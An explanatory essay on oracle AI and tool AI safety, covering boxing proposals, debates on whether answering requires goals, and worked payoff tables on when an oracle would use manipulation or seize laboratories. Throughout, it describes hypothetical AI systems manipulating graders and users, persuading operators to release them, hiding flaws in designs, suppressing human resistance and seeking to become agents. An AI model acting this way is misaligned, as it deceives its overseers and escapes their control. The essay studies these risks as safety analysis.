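# Oracle AI: why a system that only answers questions might still take harmful steps

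## What an oracle AI is and why it was proposed

An oracle AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that can affect the world only through its answers to questions. It replies with text or a number, and has no robot arms, bank account or way to send an email. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong. Another common name is "AI in a box".

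The proposal came from a worry about superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system would be very good at reaching its goals, and if its designers had got those goals slightly wrong, people might not be able to correct the mistake. An oracle looked like a way to use the system's intelligence without giving it the power to act.

A car journey can illustrate several terms used in this debate. An oracle is like a voice on a telephone helpline that can tell a lost driver which road to take but can do nothing else. A tool is an AI system that works out plans or results for people to use, and it may have more access to data, software or equipment than an oracle has. Google Maps is a tool because it reads live traffic data and draws a route but does not drive the car. An agent carries out its own plans, as a self-driving car does when it picks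 the route and then drives it. An instrumental step is something done because it helps to reach a goal, and not for its own sake, such as stopping for petrol on the way to the airport.

The distinction between tool and agent owes much to Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who drew it in May 2012 in a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity working on AI risk. In his account, both programs first calculate which action A would do best on some measure P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent executes A. Karnofsky also distinguished tools from oracles by whether they had goals. The oracles he had read about did, and their designers had either confined them or carefully built them to want to be helpful, whereas his tool had no goals of its own. Defining an oracle by what it can do leaves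 open whether it has goals, and most of the disagreement is about that question.

Few of today's question-answering products are oracles in this sense. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) describes many deployed systems as pursuing a goal contained in the question while they inspect or change files and databases and look things up on the web. The person asking sees only the question and the response, as they would with a system that could only reply.

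### What Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012. They wrote that making a superintelligent system safe in general had proved considerably harder than expected, so they looked at the narrower problem of controlling an AI that acts only by answering questions. They concluded that such an AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous.

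A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives reasons for and against oracles. One reason in favour is that a boxed oracle has no physical manipulators, so it lacks the countless ways to escape that a superintelligence in control of a factory would have.

A safe oracle might also be easier to build because its makers would have to specify fewer of their values. If libertarians, communists and several religious groups each built a safe AI that acts on its own, each group would have to write most of its own values into the machine, and the results would differ, but they would all want the same safe oracle, one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper roughly measures this difference using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of something. A group's whole set of values takes a much longer description than "stay put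 and answer accurately", so a safe oracle ought to be easier to build by many orders of magnitude. The paper offers this only as a loose estimate. Nobody has written out either description, so their lengths are guesses.

The description "only answers questions" may also need more detail than it seems to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had earlier imagined a designer who gives an AI an infinite penalty for any effect on the world other than its answers. But a running computer moves electrons, and its spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on everything nearby. Every option would therefore carry the same infinite penalty, and the rule would give the AI no guidance. Yudkowsky admitted that the example was silly, though he had heard people suggest it. It shows that a machine's action set, which is everything it can do whether or not its designers intended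 it, is larger than the set of actions the designers have in mind.

An oracle lends itself to extra precautions. Its operators could allow it only three replies, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would slow any attempt to persuade them to release it. They could reset it after every question to prevent certain long-term plans. They could also ask it only questions that people could solve themselves with enough time, and then check a random sample of its answers. They would have to choose the sample after the oracle had answered, because a system that could identify the test questions might answer only those honestly. Or they could put the same question to several isolated oracles with different designs, so that a lie would work only if all of them happened to tell the same one.

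The weak point is the person reading the answers, because a boxed machine can still talk, and a superintelligent one might be extremely persuasive. The companion paper cites a set of games in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI against people who stood to earn ten dollars if they kept him in. He persuaded three out of five to let him out. Five games between people are weak evidence about machines, but they do count against the idea that a gatekeeper only has to say no. The paper also describes two dangers that don't require the oracle to escape. The oracle could supply a brilliant piece of technology with a hidden flaw, or an economy could come to depend on the oracle so heavily that nobody dared to switch it off.

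### Whether answering needs goals

Most of these worries assume that the oracle has goals, but there is a persistent hope that it could work without any. According to Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), people who reinvent the oracle usually begin by saying, "It wouldn't need any goals at all. It would just answer questions." If that were right, the problem would nearly disappear, because a system with no goals has no reason to take instrumental steps, and its designers would not have to work out what people value before switching it on.

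Yudkowsky replied that an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think. An answer of only a hundred characters, made from twenty-six letters and a space, can take about 10^143 forms, and nearly all of them are gibberish, irrelevant or false. A system that reliably produces a true and relevant one must have some process that steers it towards correct answers. With a hard question, the steering starts well before the system composes an answer, because it has to choose which information to gather and which methods to try, and Yudkowsky expected that it would also have to improve its own code. He called this steering optimization pressure, and measured it by how small a target the process can hit in a large space of possibilities.

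He thought people overlook the pressure because they do not feel it in themselves. When someone asks the time and a friend says "7:30", the friend has no sense of pursuing a goal. Yet the friend wanted to answer, had a watch bought for that kind of purpose, and could turn their head to look at it, a skill that goes back to infancy. Answering questions seems free of goals only because the goals are so far in the background.

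If a system has the goal of answering correctly, it also has a reason to pursue sub-goals that help it do so. In an extreme case described on LessWrong, an oracle works out that it could answer a question more accurately with more computing power, so it converts all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, killing everything alive. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that some sub-goals are useful for almost any final goal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Steve Omohundro and Bostrom. Such sub-goals include acquiring energy and hardware, saving time, and resisting being shut down before the task is finished.

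Yudkowsky's claim that answering hard questions correctly requires a selective search is hard to dispute. His step from search to goals about the outside world is much less certain, and the usual counter-reply disputes that step. A kettle boils water because it can do nothing else, not because a goal of boiling water restrains it from doing other things. More complicated machines can be like this too. A web search engine is an elaborate system built for one function, and nobody had to restrain a general problem-solver to make it. On this view, such a system has subtasks, which are the stages its program runs through, but no sub-goals that it would seek new ways to achieve. A system that can only answer and a general problem-solver with the goal of answering may behave identically, but whether a system has a goal depends on how it works inside.

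Karnofsky's tool belongs on this side of the dispute. It treats its data set as fixed. If more data would improve the result, it can print out what to collect and why, but people do the collecting. He thought describing such a program as "wanting" something was a category error.

Yudkowsky disagreed in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that a planner that solves new problems better than humanity can cannot be just a simple calculation that displays its result, and he used the Rubik's Cube as an example. Mathematicians needed fifteen years to prove that some position takes at least twenty moves to solve, and another fifteen to find a program that solves every position in twenty or fewer. A machine that improved on that work would have to do original research in computer science and write code of its own.

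He also thought that the harmless-sounding last step, showing the plan to the user, requires a decision. Many good plans are too complicated for anyone to check, so the system has to choose what to say about them. Formally, it models the user, predicts how closely the user's beliefs will match reality after each possible explanation, and uses those predictions to pick one. It would then be choosing its words based on their effect on a person, which is already a way of acting on the world.

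Both sides can be right about different machines. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue applied optimization pressure by searching through enormous numbers of move sequences, but it searched only over moves on a board, so its options did not include getting a faster computer. By contrast, a system that can answer questions about engineering or politics has to represent a world that contains computers, laboratories and its own readers. Whether its search for an answer ever extends to ways of influencing them depends on how people built and trained it, so no general argument about the word "answer" can settle the question.

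Some researchers still hope to build a safe oracle. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, concedes that even a question-answering oracle may count as an agent that acts on the world indirectly, through its answers, and that this would be worrying if the oracle had any goals about the world. It proposes training a system that never acquires such goals.

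### Three ways an oracle could do harm

People arguing about oracles easily confuse largely unrelated dangers. One is misuse, as when the owner asks how to take over a country and the oracle supplies a plan that works. The fault lies with the owner, and a flawless oracle would make things worse. As the essayist Gwern notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom pointed out that even a safe and successfully boxed oracle can be misused.

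Another danger is an honest answer that does harm when people act on it. Navigation apps, which Gwern mentions, are a mild example. Each driver gets the route that looks best for them, but traffic as a whole can end up slower. A much more capable system might propose a drug or a machine with a summary that leaves out its drawback. People also check a system's answers less once they trust it.

An oracle might also take harmful steps in order to answer better. Gwern's summary of Bostrom's worries includes the possibilities that an oracle might change the world to make questions about it easier to answer, or manipulate its users into asking easy and useless questions. Yudkowsky's cartoon version is a universe filled with tiny users who ask tiny questions and get fast answers that take little computation. Nobody would have requested any of these things, and the oracle's answers could still be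 correct.

The boundaries are not always clear. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system predicts that the patient will respond to news of near and unavoidable death with suicide, which would end the disease at no cost, so it reports that prognosis. Even if the prognosis is true, the system is doing more than answering honestly, because it chose the message for what the patient would do after reading it.

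*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation. Its safety argument covers only the harm that would come from goals hidden in the system itself, not misuse or honest mistakes. This report also concerns harmful steps a system might take to give a better answer, which well-meaning owners would not be enough to prevent.

People disagree sharply about how likely an oracle AI is to take harmful steps. *What's the problem with oracular AIs*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers an AI with one week to write instructions for a perfect battery. The participants cannot agree whether it would just write the best text it could or would press for experiments, equipment and more computing power. One claim is that a single-minded oracle, which cares only about answering the present question correctly, would not bother with sneaky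 or subtle means because they are inefficient. The opposing claim is that a tool with more freedom, given a hard enough question, would try to take control of laboratories.

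## The single-minded oracle that has no use for subtle means

The person who asked about the battery in *What's the problem with oracular AIs* described a superintelligent oracle in a box and asked the forum, "How do I die?" The oracle's goal is to produce instructions that any reader could follow, not to fill the world with perfect batteries or even to make its owner understand one. Its only output is that one text, due at the end of the week.

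Another participant replied with four very short stories in which the world ends. In the first, the oracle asks for equipment and experiments. In the second, it asks how much its owner values each property of a battery, designs one that would require a trillion dollars and a factory in orbit, and says it could do better with more computing power. An engineer adds the hardware and chats with the oracle while the owner is at lunch. In the third, the oracle commiserates with its owner about a failed battery start-up until the owner starts talking about revenge. In the fourth, it hands over 23 megabytes of factory blueprints, and the owner builds the factory.

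The questioner was not convinced that the oracle would ask for computing power. Nothing that happens after the week matters to this oracle, and a message about needing better hardware does not explain how to build a battery, so sending it would waste the only output. The questioner expected an oracle without enough computing power to write up a bad or expensive battery, or copy something from Wikipedia, as a sincere best effort and not a ploy to get an upgrade. The questioner raised this objection to the first story, where the answerer accepted it as "entirely fair", but it also applies to any message that asks for help instead of describing a battery.

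Three of the four stories also break the questioner's rules, because the oracle holds a conversation when the rules allow it only one text. The answerer replied that owners would break the rules too. On this view, a conversation is more useful than a single text, and giving the oracle control of a few mechanical parts is more useful still, so competing owners will keep loosening the limits. This prediction about owners may well be true, but it doesn't refute the questioner's claim that the oracle has no reason to try anything clever while the limits hold.

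### The argument step by step

Set out in order, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The oracle is single-minded about the present question.
2. Its horizon ends with the answer. A system's horizon is how far into the future the results it cares about extend.
3. It picks the most efficient means of getting a correct answer.
4. Subtle means, such as misleading or steering the people who read the answer, are slow and uncertain compared with working on the question.
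5. So it works on the question and gives the best answer it can.

The battery questioner described a single-minded oracle with a one-week horizon. A later comment in the same exchange added efficiency, restating the oracle's mission as explaining a really good battery "with as little effort as possible". Another online discussion, *How (and why) would an AI develop a desire to escape*, defends more fully the claim that steering people is inefficient.

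That discussion opens with the argument that an AI can escape without wanting freedom. The AI considers its options and escapes if doing so would make its answer match reality most closely. Suppose someone asks for a patient's medical status. The AI can be right 90% of the time from the data alone, but every time if it escapes and kills the patient.

A sceptical commenter replied that real software lacks the computing power to go through options like that. A program that searches for the best solution has to ignore nearly everything in order to finish, and modelling people's reactions to its output would be an "enormous waste of computational power". On the same hardware, a program that modelled reactions would be much worse at a well-defined technical problem than one that stuck to the problem. Engineers already use blueprints and formulas with each other, which spares them most of the work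 of guessing how a reader will react. The commenter thought machines that were good at manipulation would be too badly handicapped to be worth worrying about.

If that is right, an oracle that could manipulate people would usually find it easier not to, and engineers would usually find it easier to build an oracle that couldn't. An oracle that cannot model its readers is more reassuring, because one that can, and has only calculated that manipulation isn't worth the effort, might decide that it is when the question is harder.

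### A comparison with made-up numbers

Suppose the oracle gains 100 points if a grader marks its answer correct, and loses points for effort. It can work directly on the question, or it can use subtle means, such as wording its answer so that the grader overlooks a weakness. Its expected score is 100 times the chance of a correct mark, minus the points it loses for effort.

| Question | Direct work | Subtle means |
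|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% chance, cost 1, net 97 | 99% chance, cost 10, net 89 |
| Hard | 5% chance, cost 1, net 4 | 30% chance, cost 10, net 20 |

On the easy question, using subtle means raises the oracle's chance of success by one percentage point, which is worth 1 point, but brings an extra penalty of 9 points. The oracle would lose 8 points by using them, as the efficiency argument implies. On the hard question, they raise the chance of success by 25 percentage points for the same extra penalty, so the oracle gains 16 points. Subtle means are now the better choice, although the oracle is as single-minded, short-sighted and efficient as before. Similarly, a taxi to the station is worth the extra fare only when the bus would get there too late.

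With these numbers, the oracle does better with subtle means whenever they raise its chance of being marked correct by more than nine percentage points. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that a question that is hard for people may be easy for a superintelligence, so direct work would nearly always be good enough. That is probably true for a great many questions, but not for those that are hard for the oracle too, and owners of a very capable oracle would have every reason to keep asking harder ones.

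If the score ignores effort, subtle means score higher even on the easy question, 99 to 98. The example of the patient uses this kind of score, since the AI kills "strictly because 100% is more than 90%", with no allowance for the effort of escaping. People who fear the oracle are often picturing a score that ignores effort, while people who don't fear it are picturing one that includes it.

Even when effort counts, its weight depends on the size of the prize. If the prize for a correct answer were 1,000 points and the penalty for effort stayed the same, direct work on the easy question would net 979 points and subtle means 980. On the hard question, direct work scores higher than subtle means if the prize is below 36 points, but below 20 points its effort penalty exceeds its expected reward, and the oracle would do better not to try. Designers who wanted a sincere attempt would have to set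 the prize between those two figures without knowing the percentages.

Partial credit is a more practical defence. The questioner expected an oracle that couldn't solve the problem to hand in a mediocre battery, which makes sense only if the oracle values a mediocre battery. Suppose a failed attempt at the hard question still earns 70 points. Working directly then nets 70.5, which is 5 points from the small chance of full marks plus 66.5 from the large chance of partial credit, minus 1 for effort. Using subtle means nets 69. The oracle therefore works directly, as it would for any partial credit above 64.

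One participant in the battery exchange attacked the defence at this point by insisting on the word "perfect". A design that reaches 99.99% of the optimum is not perfect, so this oracle gets nothing for it. As the deadline approaches, it starts looking for something to say that will make people unwittingly help it out of the box. The reply that introduced "as little effort as possible" also replaced the perfect battery with a really good one. That change gives the defender the stronger argument, but it also changes what the owner asked for.

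The designers could also give credit for admitting ignorance. If the reply "undetermined" earned 25 points, the oracle would choose it on the hard question, where its best alternative nets 20, and would still answer the easy question. But the owner would get no battery. This fits the answerer's more general complaint in the battery exchange that reducing the harm an AI can do is more or less the same as reducing its usefulness. Partial credit suggests that this isn't always true, since a mediocre battery is still of some use.

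### Does caring about one thing make a system thrifty?

A system whose only goal was a correct answer would have no reason to save effort. The electricity bill and its owner's patience would matter only if they affected the answer. The oracle in LessWrong's extreme case, which turns everything outside its box into computing hardware, has this single goal. An oracle that tries to answer correctly and with little effort has two goals, and somebody has to decide how to trade one off against the other.

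The defender can answer that limited resources will make a system economical whether or not it cares about saving them. If the oracle has one week and a fixed amount of hardware, any time it spends modelling its reader leaves less for the battery. The sceptic's point about wasted computing power relies on this scarcity, so it doesn't require the oracle to have a second goal.

Scarcity changes the calculation because the oracle now compares the best uses of a single budget. Suppose it has ten units of effort, and spending them all on direct work would raise the chance of success to 99.5% on the easy question and 12% on the hard one. Direct work then beats subtle means on the easy question, by 99.5% to 99%, even though effort no longer appears in the score. It still loses on the hard question, by 12% to 30%. So a tight budget can stop an oracle from manipulating people for a trivial gain, but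 it doesn't help much when further direct work would barely improve the chance of success.

Trying to save effort might even encourage an oracle to involve other people, since asking for help takes little effort and somebody else then does the work. The post *Tools versus agents* makes a related point about a tool that lists plans for reaching a goal. One of the easiest ways to reach almost any goal is to use a superintelligent AI, and the tool itself is one. The efficient plans at the top of its list would therefore include freeing the tool from its restrictions.

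The battery questioner can reasonably reply that help is useful only if it arrives before the answer is due. An oracle that uses its only output to request help can't then give an answer, however much help it gets. This reply has little to do with thrift.

### When many questions share one score

Another participant in the battery exchange answered "How do I die?" with "You don't." The oracle in the question was myopic, meaning that it cared only about the current answer, and this participant thought that anyone who could create such an oracle would be safe from it. The hard part is creating one, because an oracle in regular use would get a stream of questions and might care about how it does across all of them.

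Suppose that the oracle's score covers every question it will receive this year, and that one successful piece of persuasion helps with all of them, perhaps because the operators add hardware or start asking simpler questions. Suppose also that every question is as easy as the easy one in the table, and that of the 10 points subtle means take off the score, 9 are deducted once for the persuasion and 1 is deducted for the ordinary work on each question. Persuasion and direct work then score the same over nine questions. Over ten, direct work nets 970 and persuasion 971, and over a hundred the totals are 9,700 and 9,791, so persuasion that would be wasteful for a single question is worthwhile for ten or more.

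The defender would score each question separately and wipe the oracle's memory between questions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), which uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what a system could gain by influencing, supports this approach. It lists among the safety benefits of question-answering systems that designers can build them without long-term goals. But it also concludes that in the standard set-up such a system has both an incentive and the ability to influence the state of the world.

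These two findings are compatible because influence can raise an oracle's score even within a single question. An oracle that maximizes its score has to take into account everything that affects the score until someone awards it. If the owner must build and test the battery first, that may take months, during which people read the answer and act on it. The oracle's horizon can therefore end with the answer, as the argument requires, only if the grading is also finished by then.

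An oracle's incentives also depend on what its score measures. In the discussion about escape, the commenters imagined asking a superintelligent Google Maps for the fastest route to a McDonald's, and one of them supposed that it could hypnotise its user by text message. Hypnosis wouldn't improve its score if that score depended on the distance to a restaurant that existed when the user asked. But if any restaurant that existed when the user arrived would count, the program could gain by hypnotising the user into opening one at home. Forecasts have the same problem. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle scored on accuracy has an incentive to make events more predictable.

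A defender can therefore restrict the oracle to facts that were settled before it answered, such as the boiling point of ethanol, which stays the same whatever people do with the answer. The case for the harmless oracle is strong for such questions. The oracle's only remaining way to manipulate the result is through the grader, who reads the answer before marking it. If the grader is tired, the oracle might change what they believe about the boiling point. The designers could prevent that by having the right answer on file and using a simple program to compare it with the oracle's.

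### Influence that costs nothing extra

In the table, subtle means take ten times as much effort as direct work, and the argument depends on a gap of that sort. The gap may be much smaller in practice, since an oracle that replies in sentences has to choose some wording anyway. There may be hundreds of ways to describe the same battery, some more convincing than others, and a convincing description need not take more effort than a dull one. If the extra effort drops below one point, subtle means score higher even on the easy question. If they take 1.5 points of effort in total, for instance, they net 97.5, against 97 for direct work.

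Leaving something out can take even less effort, because a design without its list of drawbacks makes a shorter text. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) mentions hiding information, flattery and an air of authority as methods language models might use to try to persuade the people who rate their answers. The paper discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings of answers determine what the model learns to produce. It warns that, unless developers take special measures, this method may lead a model to win over its raters by any available means.

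The oracle could manipulate people without a separate plan to do so. *Tools versus agents* describes how persuasion could enter through the selection of plans. A plan fails if people abandon it halfway, so a tool that keeps only the plans that succeed will keep the ones that people never want to stop, at least until it is too late. These will be "ultimately seductive to the human race". The tool does have to predict how people will react, which the sceptic thought so wasteful. But it needs that prediction to tell whether any plan would succeed, so finding the seductive ones takes no extra computation.

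The sceptic's estimate fits some systems better than others. The example of advanced software in that discussion was Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer. For a program like that, or one that plays chess, a detailed model of the reader would take a lot of resources to build and isn't needed for the task. But chatbots learn from an enormous amount of human writing. To learn to continue a quarrel or a letter of apology, they almost have to learn a good deal about how people respond to words, so they acquire some model of the reader as they learn to write.

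But an AI that models its readers won't necessarily try to influence them. Another commenter distinguished systems that only predict from systems that also plan. A predictor might forecast how people will react to each possible output, but it doesn't rank those reactions, so it doesn't search for the output that gets the best one. Engineers would have to add that search. Another participant disagreed and listed five abilities: general intelligence, a model of the world, and the inclusion in that model of human reactions, of the AI's own outputs and of human reactions to those outputs. The participant thought an AI with all five would obviously manipulate people whenever that gave better expected results. These abilities aren't enough, because "better" assumes a ranking that a pure predictor lacks. The single-minded oracle does have a ranking, since it prefers outputs that count as correct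 answers, so it is hard to defend on the same grounds as a pure predictor.

Designers can also choose forms of answer that leave little room for influence. A map program that can only recommend a restaurant has almost no way to change the world through its reply. A program that designs robots has many more ways, since it could include a function that the builders don't notice. One commenter objected that a design with a hidden function would not be the correct answer, and that only a kind of AI nobody would deliberately create could treat it as one. The objection holds if "correct" means what the owner had in mind, but if it means what the grader marks as correct, the design loses no points for a hidden function that the grader misses. The oracle would still have no reason to include the function unless it gained something by doing so, and it is hard to see what an oracle with a short horizon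 would gain.

### Whether training would produce such an oracle

The battery questioner could set the oracle's goal by writing it down. Developers of modern AI systems have less control. They score a system's outputs and adjust the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and any goal it ends up with is a by-product of that process.

A system that answers well in training might be aiming at correct answers, as the argument assumes, or it might be reward-seeking. A reward-seeking system aims at whatever the grader will score highly, even where users or developers want something else. The two goals lead to different answers only when the grader makes mistakes. The numbers in the table count any answer that the grader accepts, so they describe a reward-seeking oracle.

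A third possibility is that the system's goal concerns what its actions lead to well after it has answered the present question. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour in training to gain power, calls this a "beyond-episode goal". An episode is a stretch of activity that training scores as a unit, here one question and its answer. The report lists such goals as one of three prerequisites for scheming. The model must also understand that it is in training and what training will reward, and it must believe that scoring well now will bring more power to itself or to other AIs, and so serve its goals.

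In training, a model like that could give exactly the same answers as a single-minded oracle. Scoring each question separately would not rule it out, because the period over which designers add up the points doesn't directly determine how far ahead the trained system's goals extend.

The defender can reasonably reply that training gives no credit for anything after the episode, so there is no obvious reason it would produce a system that plans beyond the episode. A system of limited size that used part of its capacity for distant plans would also have less left for answering the question. A commenter made a similar argument about Watson. If IBM were told that further improvements would at some point make Watson hypnotise its makers, it would want to know when this would happen, such as once Watson had access to the internet, could alter its own search algorithms, or controlled a firewall.

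Training could teach an oracle to persuade through an obvious mechanism. Human graders can give better marks to answers that flatter or mislead them, and researchers can test trained chatbots for the results. The mechanism that would give an oracle goals beyond the episode is more speculative. *Scheming AIs* expects some advanced systems, such as those that carry out tasks live on the public internet, to understand their own situation by default, since this understanding is useful for the work and the information is easy to find. An oracle in a sealed box is less like those systems, and understanding its situation would not by itself give it a long-range goal.

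The training most likely to produce the oracle that the defender has in mind would ask one question at a time and use a program to check each response against a correct answer already on file. This training would reward neither persuasion nor planning ahead, so the system would probably learn to answer plainly. But people want an oracle for questions whose answers nobody has on file. Many of these are hard, and a person often has to judge the result. The oracle might continue to answer plainly on these questions. A good record on questions with answers on file is only weak evidence that it would, because an oracle that considered every available means would also have chosen to answer those plainly.

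## The tool with more freedom that seeks control of laboratories

A chemist who wants to know whether a new battery material will survive a thousand charges has to charge it a thousand times. If nobody has made the material before, no book or database contains the result. A superintelligent oracle might be able to rule out most of the bad candidates by calculation before anyone made them. But if two candidates still looked equally good, someone would have to test them to find out which was better, and an oracle can't run tests.

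Barnett and Gillen (2024) wrote *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. They argue that scientific projects on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb generally need many facts that nobody has yet discovered, so training can't have put those facts into the system beforehand. One of their examples is Hodgkin and Huxley's discovery of how nerve cells carry signals, which they made by putting electrodes inside the cells. They could do this only because some squid have extremely large nerve fibres, which somebody had to notice first.

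Barnett and Gillen call this kind of science outcome-oriented, meaning that people can describe the result they want but not the steps that lead to it. It is like asking for a cake without giving a recipe. For cancer, the outcome might be a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. Nobody can specify the steps to that outcome, so the system has to work them out and get around obstacles that nobody predicted. Not all useful work is like this, and Barnett and Gillen mention writing fairly simple code as something an AI can do both well and safely.

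### From a missing measurement to control over people

Suppose a tool working on the battery has internet access, a budget and some laboratory robots. It calculates that its best design will probably fail, because it doesn't know how one material behaves when hot. To find out by experiment, it needs a furnace and some of the material. A university owns the furnace and has booked it for other work until the spring, so the tool would get its result sooner if it controlled the furnace. After that, the main risk to the battery is that somebody cuts the budget, takes the furnace back or turns off the tool, so controlling those people would help too. Each of these steps is instrumental, and none requires hostility toward the university.

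Barnett and Gillen make the same point about people in general. People want resources for their own purposes, so they compete with the system. They can also fight back, which may make them "one of the largest threats to the AI achieving its goals".

The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a more lurid version in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours, it has read all the medical literature and thought of millions of compounds to test. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumour because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

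Each step is less certain than the one before. A system that lacks a measurement will almost certainly need an experiment, but it needs to control the equipment only if the owners won't run the experiment soon enough or well enough, and to control the people only if they are likely to interrupt. If a technician is going to run the test on Tuesday anyway, the tool gains nothing by taking over the building on Monday. But in Russell's story, the words "as quickly as possible" remove most of the reasons to wait.

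### The earlier numbers with laboratories added

In the table below, a tool that can also get experiments done is given the hard question from the previous section. The numbers are still made up, and the prize is still 100 points.

| Option on the hard question | Chance of success | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work | 5% | 1 | 4 |
| Subtle means | 30% | 10 | 20 |
| Asking people to run experiments | 60% | 30 | 30 |
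| Running the laboratories itself | 80% | 20 | 60 |
| Running the laboratories against resistance | 40% | 20 | 20 |

Asking people takes the most effort because the tool has to explain every experiment, wait for somebody to be free and sort out misunderstandings. If nobody stops it, the tool does best by running the laboratories itself. On the easy question, where direct work nets 97, even a laboratory that never failed would net only 80, so the tool would leave the laboratory alone. According to the efficiency argument, an oracle would just work on the question. But with a harder question and more available actions, the same preference for efficient means leads the tool to take over the laboratories.

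People who find a program running their laboratory without permission will probably unplug machines and change passwords. If their resistance cuts the tool's chance of success from 80% to 40%, running the laboratories has a net value of only 20, and asking people becomes the better choice. Asking is better whenever the tool's chance of success on its own is below 50%.

That is reassuring only if the tool can't easily prevent the resistance. If it could do so with another 20 points of effort, perhaps by keeping its plans quiet until nobody could stop them, its chance of success would return to 80%, it would net 40 points, and asking would again be the worse option. The tool would accept up to 30 extra points of effort to prevent resistance, or up to 210 if a correct answer were worth 1,000 points. This is why the argument involves control over people who could interrupt the work.

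Owners can also make asking more attractive. If they accepted requests so readily that asking lost the tool 5 points, and ran the experiments carefully enough to succeed 70% of the time, asking would net 65 points. The tool would then choose asking over running the laboratories itself, even if it met no resistance.

### What the argument assumes

For a tool to seek control of laboratories, all of the following have to be true:

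1. Existing data can't settle the question, and experiments could.
2. The tool's score depends on an outcome, such as a battery that works, and its horizon is long enough for the experiments to finish.
3. Control of the laboratories is in its action set, or it can get people to put it there.
4. Its search for an answer covers actions of that kind as well as designs for batteries.
5. Compared with asking, control improves its chances by enough to make up for any extra effort and resistance.
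6. It doesn't care about anything else enough to hold back.

The argument doesn't apply to the boxed oracle that has one week to write one text, because it has neither the equipment nor the time. So someone can believe that this oracle would be harmless and that a freer tool would be harmful. Disagreements about the freer tool are usually about whether it would act on its plans, whether its owners would let it, or whether it would have any scruples.

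### Tools that only print the plan

Holden Karnofsky's tool would show people its plans without acting on them. His model was Google Maps, in a passage quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The program has no reason to trick the driver, who can change the settings or ignore the advice. IBM's Watson could likewise display its top candidate answers with a score for each, instead of speaking one of them. Karnofsky thought that programmers can separate the calculation from whatever happens next in nearly all modern software, so they can always choose to display the result. He expected advanced AI to work this way too. Such a tool would describe the heat test that the battery needs and leave the rest to people.

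Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, thought that the plan itself could be dangerous. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), he argued that because the tool is such a useful resource, the best plan it could find for almost any goal would be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal."

A subtler plan could copy the tool's software into another system, or arrange for people to consult the tool at every stage and always follow its advice. The second seems especially likely in research, where somebody has to interpret the results of every experiment. *Tools versus agents* similarly argues that the tool will give high ratings to plans that keep people coming back for more advice, since plans work better when the tool supervises them.

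A commenter objected that a tool normally does nothing until someone gives it a task, and that a tool told to do some limited thing "and stop" won't create an agent to pursue the same goal, because the agent wouldn't stop. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, and the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent.

The objection does count against a tool that seizes a laboratory on its own initiative. But the reply depends only on an owner reading the top plan on the list, seeing that it would probably work and agreeing to it. The tool could be completely honest about the plan.

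The tool's honesty depends on how it scores its plans. Another commenter pointed out that Karnofsky's tool isn't trying to bring its goal about. It reports which plans would do best if somebody carried them out, so making a plan sound attractive wouldn't raise its score. If a tool instead scores plans by what will happen after people read the list, an attractive description can raise a plan's score, as with the seductive plans in the previous section. A user might not be able to tell from the list alone which kind of tool wrote it.

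### Owners who want the tool to do more

Gwern doubts that owners would be satisfied with a printed plan. They want to reach their destination without driving, and good directions are a substitute for that. Similarly, a company that wants to sell batteries has little use for a list of experiments except as a step towards a battery.

Speed is one reason to give the tool more freedom. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a process can get when only one part of it speeds up. If human oversight takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, the program can never run more than twice as fast, however good it gets. Suppose each round of battery tests takes two days in the laboratory and eight days of people reading, discussing and approving. Infinitely fast robots would only cut the ten days to eight, while removing the people would cut them to two.

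This can happen gradually, as it did in chess. When people first teamed up with chess programs, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and people picked from its suggestions. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided who won, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Gwern's other reason is that freedom makes a system better at finding answers. A tool has to learn from the data people give it, while an agent can choose what to find out next. For example, a medical trial that analyses results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can act as a tool by doing nothing except communicate. He notes that this assumes the agent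 has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also covers only success at the task, and a system could beat every tool at designing batteries and still do much more damage.

Barnett and Gillen also expect people to slow the work down. A person who decides what the system should learn next has to understand both the problem and what the system already knows, so the research would go little faster than human research. Their benchmark is a thirtyfold speed-up, which would leave people with about 3% of the work. An owner who doesn't understand the problem may approve whatever the system asks for, in which case the system is, in their words, "using the human as a puppet". They concede that even this owner might refuse something obviously harmful.

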